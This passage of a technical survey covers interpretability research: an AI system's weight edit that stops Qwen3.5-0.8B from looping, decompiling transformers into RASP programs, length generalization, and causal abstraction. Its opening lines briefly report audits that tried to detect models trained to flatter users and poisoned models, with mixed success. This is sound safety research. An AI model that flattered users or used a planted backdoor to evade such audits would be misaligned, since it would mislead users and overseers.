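With Python, Astra identified exactly which attention heads copy earlier text in three small language models that predict text letter by letter. Maier notes that it used a method published by Elhage and colleagues, which casts some doubt on the suggestion that Astra surpasses what people can do. Given only the weights, Astra failed in all four attempts to tell which of two versions of Google's Gemma 3 270M had been trained to flatter users. After Takehi and colleagues let it see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it succeeded on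 all three pairs, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The Turing team's audits for poisoned language models also produced mixed results.

### How Astra stopped Qwen from looping

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Under the settings in the MIT experiment, it usually got stuck repeating itself. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its attempts reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra's task was to improve the model at mathematics without gradients, and the prompt mentioned looping as a possible cause.

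*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pair containing a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It ran Qwen on all eight and subtracted the average residual stream for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction u in which the stream shifts when the model loops.

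Each MLP layer adds to the residual stream a weighted sum Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ, where the vectors wⱼ are columns of a weight matrix and the activations hⱼ set how much of each column to add. The amount of looping direction in a column is uᵀwⱼ. Astra changed columns as follows:

wⱼ → wⱼ − α(uᵀwⱼ)u

Setting α = 1 removes a column's push towards looping, and α = 6 reverses it, so a column that used to add 1 unit of u adds −5. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 columns in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of attempts that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

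Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle and did not add mathematical ability. When they tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The sixfold gain also depends on the starting point. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen* (2026) describes an independent re-run in which unedited Qwen scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, its default setting.

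Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra reinvented activation steering, a known technique that adds a chosen direction to a model's internal vectors while it runs. The algebra supports this. If v lists the changes to the columns, the edit adds (v·h)u to the residual stream, which is steering along u with a strength that depends on the current activations h. Wang and colleagues improved the edit further by training v. They credit Astra with one good idea, computing the direction from short texts it invented, which worked substantially better than computing it from Qwen's real output.

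Barry shows that much of Astra's search was also unnecessary. Finding u took it 15 minutes, but choosing the columns and α took about eight hours of trial and error. For a fixed u, this choice is a linear program, a standard type of problem with linear constraints. The push v·h must be strongly negative on tokens inside a loop and close to zero on productive ones, and among the solutions the solver looks for the one with the smallest Σⱼ|vⱼ|, which leaves most columns unchanged. A couple of one-minute runs gave these results:

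| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Linear program, direction from a simple repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% |

The last row involves no language model except Qwen itself, and it comes within about three points of Astra.

Ordinary training was another missing baseline. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained up to 139,750 of Qwen's weights for two to nine minutes on Qwen's own correct answers to other problems. At the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's about 46%. At 4,096 tokens, Syed's scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. The two edits combined scored 62.2% at the full length, so Astra's edit contributes something that this training did not produce. The training had mainly changed weights on nearly constant channels. Qwen has no biases, and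 changing the weights on a constant channel has the same effect as adding one.

### Fact tables and task vectors

Transformers suit gradient descent, but a language model that writes weights need not use them. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, asked three language models to build something that answers four-option school science questions, giving them ten labelled examples and a place to run code. When free to choose a design, all three built a table of facts. They wrote sentences such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly", and a script turned each sentence into a row marking which concepts it contains. The main part of an option's score is

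max over rows of (overlap with the question) × (overlap with the option)

For the question "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the row about hollow bones supports the right answer with a score of 70, while the best rows for the three wrong options score 13 to 22. Claude Opus 5.5's best table answered 54.4% of the test questions correctly. A two-layer transformer with weights written by Claude got 36.1%, and a transformer of the same kind trained from scratch on 3,358 questions got 29.8%. But Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained on ordinary text then fine-tuned on the same 3,358 questions, got 82.1%.

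These tables have parameters, but they are symbolic by most of the criteria in the first section. A person can read every row, and deleting a row changes about one of the 3,530 test answers. So, given a choice, the language models wrote symbolic tables rather than the kind of network that training produces.

Editing a pretrained model is different because the editor can use what the model learned in training. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) gave four language models 16 examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital or the opposite of a word, and had them edit Qwen2.5-0.5B to do the task with no examples in its prompt. Before editing, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored almost zero without examples and 89.3% with them, so it already had the knowledge but needed the examples to identify the task.

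The editors usually measured how the 16 examples shift the residual stream and wrote this shift, known as a task vector, into the weights. In the sparsest edits, they stored it in a few MLP units that fire only when the prompt has the right format. Finished edits by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 88.5% and typically changed about 8,500 weights, or 0.002% of the model. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave 86.5% to 88.2%, but the editors had the advantage of being able to add examples from their own knowledge. On one split where Skianis and Likas forbade this, Fable 5.1 reached 79.5%, below every fine-tuning method.

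The edits also depended heavily on the exact prompt format. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still got 89%. Telling the editor in advance that its edits would be scored on four wordings raised average accuracy across the four from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%.

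## Recovering programs from trained transformers

Astra's Breakout network was easy to turn back into code because Astra had worked from a plan. Training by gradient descent involves no such plan, so we need another reason to expect a short program inside a trained transformer. The main one is length generalization, or success on inputs longer than any seen in training. A network that has learned a general procedure should keep working on longer inputs, while one that has memorized answers or found a shortcut for short inputs will usually fail. Some transformers do generalize to longer inputs, and the tasks on which they succeed have something in common.

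### Short programs and long inputs

Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L to predict which tasks these are. Their conjecture concerns transformers trained until they are nearly perfect on the training lengths. Such a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if:

1. one fixed set of weights can do the task at every length;
2. the method can be written as a short RASP-L program;
3. the training data rule out every shorter program that works in training but fails on longer inputs.

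They tested the conjecture on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Trained on up to 60 tokens, nearly perfect at 150 |
| Find the most frequent letter | Yes | Trained on up to 10, the median run got 50% right at 60 |
| Copy without repeated tokens | Yes | Trained on up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort | Yes | Trained on up to 35, strong at 50 |
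| Copy with repeated tokens | None known | Failed |
| Add two numbers | None known | No better than chance 5 tokens past the training length |
| Parity | None known | No better than chance 5 tokens past the training length |

The third condition matters in practice. When all the training sequences for the counting task had the same length, the transformer did not generalize at all.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the format of the hard tasks so that short RASP-L programs could solve them. For parity, they labelled each bit with a letter and had the network write down a running answer. Given the bits 0 0 1 1 0 with labels a to e, it writes "+ c − d +", meaning even at the start, odd after the 1 at c, and even again after the 1 at d. To write each token, the network only has to find the next 1 or flip the sign. Every network trained this way on up to 40 bits was perfectly accurate on 50 bits,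 which suggests that program length matters, and not just how easy a task is for any network.

For addition, the researchers labelled the digits and had the network write the answer from the last digit to the first, so it could work out each carry as it went. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry ran through the whole number. With the answer in the usual order, networks failed on long carries until the training data included many more examples of them, as the third condition would suggest. Changing the format can also lower accuracy, as happened with one way of writing out the steps for finding the most frequent letter, which looks natural to people but needs a longer RASP-L program.

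In another experiment, a transformer had to decide whether 20 bits were all 1, and the last five bits were 1 in every training example. When tested on inputs with a 0 among those five bits, it got every one right. The idea that transformers tend to learn short RASP-L programs predicts this, because searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line and skipping the last five positions would take more. An earlier theory, that networks learn the simplest polynomial that fits the data, wrongly predicts that the transformer will ignore those five bits.

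Program length is only a rough measure of how hard a program is to learn. Several lines of RASP-L can fit into one layer. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiments, trained networks behaved like the program with more rules but fewer layers. Zhou and colleagues themselves mention depth as a possible replacement for length.

### A theorem about an idealized learner

Huang and colleagues made the conjecture precise by replacing RASP-L with their extended C-RASP, and proved a version of it for an idealized learner. For each n, this learner picks a transformer that accepts inputs up to length n, is correct on every input up to length n/2, and has a nearly minimal penalty. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention that depends on position alone.

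If the task has a program in this extended C-RASP, then from some n onwards the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. The program guarantees that a solution with a bounded penalty exists at every length, and only finitely many algorithms have a penalty within that bound. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some length. Once n/2 reaches that length, the learner can no longer choose that algorithm, so eventually only correct ones are left.

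Real training does not minimize this penalty, and it uses a sample of inputs, not all of them. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* calls the C-RASP account the most predictive one known, but cites a proof that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general. For the smaller dialect C-RASP₊, the length is computable but can be exponential. The paper makes it polynomial by measuring strings in compressed form, with repeated blocks written as powers.

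The predictions held up well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers generalized to longer inputs when the task had a C-RASP program and failed when it did not. The researchers also tried 17 regular languages, all of which recurrent networks handle well. The transformers generalized on the 13 for which the researchers had found programs and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists.

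There are exceptions, some of which depend on the test. The transformers in *The Counting Power of Transformers* did well on longer inputs in tasks that C-RASP cannot express. FlipFlop, which amounts to finding the last symbol that is not an e, is also disputed. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses C-RASP with positions to explain why transformers keep making occasional errors on it, and Huang and colleagues saw them fail on a version of it. But in a later experiment, a one-layer transformer scored 100% on an equivalent language at up to 150 tokens. The test strings were random, so they probably included few of the hard cases that earlier researchers had built deliberately. Changing the architecture can also help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* reports that looped transformers beat its baselines on parity, copying and addition.

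None of this shows that a trained transformer contains the program that predicts its success. Zhou and colleagues explicitly did not claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones, and left the question to others.

### One attention head as four selectors

Huang returned to that question with Bakalova and others in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). Their method losslessly rewrites a trained transformer as a program in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), then removes as much of the program as possible.

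D-RASP keeps the overall form of RASP but follows real attention more closely. Its selectors hold real-valued scores instead of RASP's true or false values. `aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, applies softmax and uses the resulting weights to average a variable. `element_wise_op` represents an MLP, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

An exact translation requires one assumption, about layer normalization. At each position, normalization computes

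γ(x − x̄)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where x̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the numbers in the vector x, γ and β come from training, and ε is tiny. Dividing by σ mixes all the variables together, so the method replaces γ/√(σ² + ε) with a constant γ′, which leaves a linear operation that can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. If this replacement does not change the network's behaviour, the D-RASP program reproduces the network exactly.

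Take a network with one layer and one head. Before the first layer, the vector at position i is the sum of a token vector tᵢ and a position vector pᵢ. The head's score for reading from position j at position i is then

(tᵢ + pᵢ) W_QK (tⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = tᵢ W_QK tⱼᵀ + tᵢ W_QK pⱼᵀ + pᵢ W_QK tⱼᵀ + pᵢ W_QK pⱼᵀ

Each of the four terms becomes a selector:

| Selector | Depends on | A pattern it could express |
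|---|---|---|
| Token to token | Which letters are at i and j | An x reads from other x's |
| Token to position | The letter at i and the number j | An x reads from the start |
| Position to token | The number i and the letter at j | Position 3 reads from a's |
| Position to position | The numbers i and j | Each position reads from the one before |

Suppose that on "x a c x", the first selector gives 2 whenever both letters are x, the last gives 1 for the position just before, and the other two give 0. At the final x, the total scores for the four positions are 2, 0, 1 and 2. Softmax converts these to weights of 0.40, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40, so the averaged token variable is 0.80 for x, 0.05 for a and 0.15 for c.

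A reader can interpret these numbers because the rows and columns stand for letters or positions. With 26 letters, the token-to-token selector comes from a 26 × 26 table, whether the residual stream has 16 dimensions or 256. The tables also avoid the rotation problem from the first section, because rotating the residual stream and the matching weights leaves all four tables unchanged.

The head applies its shares to both tokens and positions, which gives two new variables. With the two input variables and the MLP's output, that makes five variables, and each contributes to the prediction through its own `project`. The program has 13 lines: four selectors, two aggregations, one MLP, five projections and a final softmax.

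### From sixteen million lines to three

Deeper networks produce far longer programs. Information can pass through a head or go around it, so each head adds a copy of every variable that already exists. A layer with four heads therefore turns 2 variables into 10. To make the MLP easier to read, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues try to split it into a sum of parts that each take one input, which doubles the total to 20. Every further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten again. Each head also needs a selector for every pair of variables, so the number of lines eventually grows about a hundredfold per layer:

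| Layers, with four heads each | Variables at the end | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

The same formula gives about 6 × 10³² lines for the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Nobody could write out such a program, so the pruning starts with connections between whole components. One connection, such as a head's output feeding a later MLP, corresponds to many lines of the program. To test a connection, the method replaces what passes through it with a constant, which carries no information about the input. If the network's outputs barely change, the connection is unnecessary.

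Testing the connections one at a time would be slow. The method instead gives each one a gate with a trainable probability of staying open, and trains all the gates together to minimize

(difference from the original outputs) + λ × (expected number of open connections)

The difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The same training also sets the constants and the γ′ of each normalization step. A larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate program, so the researchers try many values. After this first round, they expand only the surviving connections into separate paths and prune again. A third round prunes individual selectors.

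The remaining lines still contain large tables of numbers and small neural networks. Where possible, the method replaces these with simple library operations called primitives, such as `k==q`, which matches equal values, `k==q-1`, which finds the previous position, and an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector. A replacement is kept if the program's output still matches the network's almost as often as before. When no primitive fits a table, further training pushes its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers.

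The researchers count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every position the network was trained on. A later section discusses whether a program that passes this test is the right description of the network.

A one-layer and a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent letter reduced to equivalent three-line programs, the first from 56 lines and the second from more than 16 million. Both programs average the letters seen so far and output the one with the largest share.

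### A recovered program for nested brackets

Another network learned to say which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. It has one layer, two heads and a 256-dimensional residual stream. The method recovered this program:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
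```

The first line has no selectors, so attention is spread evenly and `a1` contains each symbol's share of the input so far, including the start marker. The second line turns these shares into a score for each symbol. The third passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth turns each one into a separate yes-or-no prediction, because more than one symbol may be allowed.

The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share serves as a unit of measurement. After "((", the shares are 1/3 for the marker and 2/3 for "(". The difference between opening and closing brackets is twice the marker's share, which means that two brackets are still open. The second line applies these rules:

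| Input so far | Share of marker, "(" and ")" | Open brackets | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | "(" or the end |
| (( | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2 | "(" or ")" |
| (((( | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | ")" |
| (()) | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0 | "(" or the end |

The program agreed with the network on 99% of inputs. But no primitive could replace its second line, the most important step, so that line is still a small neural network. The researchers worked out the rules in the table from that small network's outputs on sample inputs.

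In the recovered programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. A person has to read a table or a set of examples to understand the rest. In two of the published programs, substituting primitives reduced match accuracy to 80% and 86%, below the 90% threshold for success.

Other programs are easier to follow, and not all of them use the method a person would expect:

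| Task | Method in the recovered program |
|---|---|
| Copy without repeated tokens | One head notes which token came before each position. A second finds where the current token appears in that record and copies the token there. |
| Sort | The head attends most to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the MLP picks the one with the largest share. |
| Even number of a's, with no other letters | The MLP compares the current position with the position of the start marker, without counting letters. |
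| Blocks of a's, b's, c's, d's and e's, in that order | A table lists which letters may follow the current one. Attention plays no part. |

The copying program is the one that Zhou and colleagues had proposed before anyone could check for it.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained networks with 1, 2 or 4 layers, 1, 2 or 4 heads per layer and 16 to 256 dimensions, each on a single task with inputs of up to 50 tokens. For each task they kept the network that did best on longer inputs. In the table below, a network generalized if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens:

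| | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, addition and copying with repeated tokens, the same three tasks that had no known RASP-L program.

This is the best evidence yet that length generalization comes from something like a short program, but it has weaknesses. Some successes are almost trivial. One of the nine decompiled languages consists of all strings of 1s, so the correct prediction is always "another 1, or the end", and the recovered program computes nothing from its input. The five languages on which networks generalized but were not decompiled are not obviously harder than the others. They include FlipFlop, but also repetitions of "abab" and strings that never contain three 0s in a row. The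 method recovered programs for brackets nested two, four and twelve deep but failed at a depth of three, where the network was perfectly accurate, and a difference in the task can hardly explain that failure.

In practice, almost every result depended on the assumption about normalization. All five of those networks failed because making normalization linear changed their behaviour too much. The researchers could prune such networks when they kept the original normalization, but most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90%. So most of the failed networks would probably have produced long programs even without the linear assumption.

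The comparison also puts networks that don't generalize at somewhat of a disadvantage, because a program has to match their answers on long inputs too, where those answers are wrong and perhaps erratic. The researchers checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and did badly at 101 to 150. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six, but match accuracy for the other three stayed close to zero. A network can therefore answer correctly on the training lengths through a process that the method cannot reduce to a short program.

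Repeating the training weakens the link further. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had generalized, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed:

| Task | Generalized | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |
| Count | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
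| Copy without repeated pairs of tokens | 10 | 7 |
| Copy without repeated tokens | 7 | 7 |
| Reverse without repeated tokens | 8 | 9 |

The two columns are close but not identical. At least two networks yielded a program but did not generalize well, and at least three generalized but did not yield a program. The recovered programs were fairly stable. The ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different patterns of surviving connections, but all reduced to the same program.

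A network can also change its method during training without visibly changing its behavior. The researchers twice decompiled the network trained to copy text with no repeated pairs of tokens, and it was almost perfect at both points in its training. The earlier program finds the right place in the text by adding two selectors, one for each token of the pair. In the later program, an MLP first combines each token with the two before it, and then a single selector compares the combinations.

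Recovering programs from large language models is still a long way off. The networks in these experiments have at most four layers and do one task each. The method also needs a separate learned vector for every position, as in GPT-2, but most current models encode positions differently. Normalization may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since Baroni and co-workers removed it from models as large as GPT-2 XL with little loss of performance. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They suggest looking for smaller programs inside it. The two-step copying method is a promising example, since researchers have found heads that work this way, known as induction heads, in real language models.

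### Training a network that converts to code

Another approach is to make the network readable from the start. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) train a modified transformer by gradient descent and then convert it automatically into a discrete program that people can read. This is possible because the variables and attention patterns are discrete, which leaves no fractional values such as 0.40 and 0.15 to interpret, and because each head writes its output into new dimensions of the residual stream instead of adding it to what is already there. The contributions of different heads therefore stay separate, so there is no need to separate them after training, as there is with D-RASP.

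The conversion needs no pruning and no assumption about normalization. But it works only for networks trained under these restrictions, so it cannot be used to find out what an existing language model has learned. A future language model would have to be trained under the same restrictions, which might make it less capable. *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, a 2025 follow-up by Lai-Dang et al., is about the gap between performance and interpretability.

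### Training a second network to decompile

Tracr lets researchers treat decompilation as a translation problem. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen generated random RASP programs, compiled each one and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. With about half a million pairs of programs and weights, the decompiler reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. Two programs with different code can behave identically if, for instance, they define two independent variables in a different order.

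These results cover only compiled transformers. Tracr's weight tables are mostly zeros, with clear lines and triangles where a selector compares positions or tokens, while the tables of a trained network look almost random. The data also contained no programs that Tracr cannot compile. Training a decompiler for ordinary networks in the same way would require many thousands of such networks paired with correct programs, and producing those programs is the problem the decompiler is meant to solve. The decompiler also had roughly a thousand times as many weights as the networks it could decompile. At that ratio, a decompiler for a language model with a billion weights would need a trillion.

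### Python from recurrent networks

Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, return to the recurrent networks that Omlin and Giles studied. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), trains a small recurrent network on a task, simplifies it and tries to express its memory vectors as whole numbers or bits. This turns the network into a finite state machine. MIPS then searches for a short formula for each update and writes the result as Python. For parity, the memory should reduce to one bit, and the rule would be to flip that bit whenever the input is 1.

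On a benchmark of 62 algorithmic tasks that recurrent networks can learn, MIPS found correct programs for 32. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. Unlike GPT-4, MIPS did not learn from human-written code, so its programs came from the trained networks and the search for formulas.

MIPS is further from large language models than D-RASP is. It depends on a small memory that the network updates by the same rule at every step. A transformer's attention can draw on every earlier position, so the information it can use grows with the input. MIPS also needs the memory to take discrete values that a short formula can describe, which is plausible for parity or addition but much less so for ordinary text.

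## When a program is a true description of a network

Calling a program a description of a network can mean that the two give the same outputs, that they go through the same internal steps, or that the program predicts what the network will do when someone alters its internals. Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence of another. For example, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* calls a program "causally faithful" if it reaches a 90% threshold, but that threshold measures agreement between outputs. The other evidence that these programs describe the network is that the method derives them from the network's own weights.

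### Three programs for one small network

Take four inputs, each 0 or 1, and three programs:

```
A:  (x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4)
B:  (x1 == x3) == (x2 == x4)
C:  the number of 1s is even
```

They agree on all 16 possible inputs, so no test of outputs can tell them apart. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network for this task. Its first layer has four neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). Let d₁ be the sum of the first two neurons and d₂ the sum of the other two. The later layers compute

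y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and the answer is yes when y is 0. If both pairs match, d₁ and d₂ are 0 and so is y. If only one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. If neither matches, the expression inside the ReLU is −1.98, so y is 0 again.

An interchange intervention tests whether the network works like program A. It runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the values of some neurons with the values they take on a second input, the source. Suppose the first two neurons hold A's first comparison. The researcher swaps only those neurons, swaps the first comparison in the program, and checks whether the answers still agree. With 1, 1, 0, 0 as the base, where the normal answer is yes:

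| Source | A predicts | B predicts | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

The network does what A predicts both times. B's comparisons can't be stored in other neurons in the first layer or after it, because all four first-layer neurons are 0 on both 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, while both comparisons change from false to true. The same argument rules out C, whose count changes from 2 to 0.

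If we add two neurons that record B's comparisons but have no outgoing connections, we can read off every step of B from the network, as well as every step of A. But swapping the new neurons' values doesn't change the output, as it should if the network were using B. So a network can compute every step of a program without using those steps to produce its output.

The general condition comes from a theory called causal abstraction. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the program, and a map ω translates changes to the network into changes to the program. The program abstracts the network if, for every permitted change i,

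τ(result of running the network with i) = result of running the program with ω(i)

In practice, researchers sample many pairs of inputs and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the program and the network agree. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version of the condition also assigns each variable a separate group of neurons.

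Trained networks rarely meet the stricter version directly. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on a task like this one, they found no group of neurons that worked as one of A's comparisons, but they did find coordinates that worked this way after rotating the layer's vector. The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains a reversible map φ by gradient descent. It applies φ to the layer's vector, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and applies φ⁻¹ to return to the original neurons. The hardest question about these tests is how much freedom φ should have, and philosophers faced a version of it decades ago.

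### The rock that runs every program

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. We can label its conditions during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇, then define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires.

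In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly argued that on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

Chalmers replied that Putnam had reproduced only one run of the automaton. An implementation must also get right the transitions that didn't occur in that run. If C leads to D in the automaton's table, it must be true that the rock would have moved to D if it had been in C. The transitions that did occur must also be reliable, but a slightly different breeze might have sent the rock from a to something other than b.

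This reply needs strengthening, as Chalmers shows with a counterexample of his own. Imagine a system with a clock, which reliably ticks through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. For an automaton in which A and B alternate and so do C and D, interpret the system's states like this:

| Dial | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A |
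| 2 | C | D | C |

With the dial at 1, the system never enters C. But if the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D, so even the transitions that never happen match the automaton's. Most physical systems contain parts that can serve as a clock and a dial, and any such system implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have several components, and required a separate part of the physical system for each component.

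Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out his example of a wall that runs WordStar. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol, so a computation always depends on an observer's interpretation. This objection matters less for a language model, because its developers have already settled what its inputs and outputs stand for. What computation the model performs between them is still open, and even a strict definition may not give a single answer. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir discusses cases in which one system implements several automata at the same time, and asks whether any theory of implementation can avoid them.

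### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in neural networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A program could compute this as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough for the researchers to enumerate possible explanations and test them:

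| Candidates | Test | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits, meaning parts of the network that work alone | Same outputs | 85 |
| Ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates | Same steps | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Places in the network for the variables of two chosen formulas | Same response to interchange interventions | 159 |

The last number covers only two formulas, while the researchers' enumeration method gives 56 for XOR, so it is less reassuring than it looks next to the number above it. Both formulas passed. Some of the 159 placements put the same formula in different neurons, which matters if you want to edit the network but not if you only want to know its method.

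Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. The researchers could not search a whole image classifier this way, but they found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

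Apart from added noise, XOR has only four inputs, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. Richer tasks might eliminate more candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that somebody would have to show this. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. They also discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable when the explanations make the same predictions, but it doesn't help people choose between explanations that disagree about an untested case.

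### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to neurons directly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function, and proved something close to Putnam's claim. Every network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
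- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some setting that would produce each output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The proof resembles Putnam's grouping of the rock's states. Every input produces a different vector at the layer, so a complicated enough map can label each vector with whatever values the program's variables have on that input. When a swap creates a new combination of values, the map can send that combination to a vector that makes the remaining layers give the required answer.

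Maps of this kind can be learned in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed program has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Only the two largest models had learned the task, but with a flexible enough map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models of every size. An untrained model's weights are random, so it has no method for completing the sentence, and the map must have supplied one.

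The maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in their training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply around failures of this kind. They accept that any network implements any algorithm in a minimal sense, because the right changes to its internals would control it as the algorithm specifies. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs or after further training. If a child uses program A to tell whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A map fitted to one set of names gives no reason to expect similar success on new inputs.

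Another response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. On Pythia, linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely than flexible ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues admit, however, that they cannot formally justify trusting linear maps more for that reason. The restriction also rules out variables that a network stores in a more complicated way.

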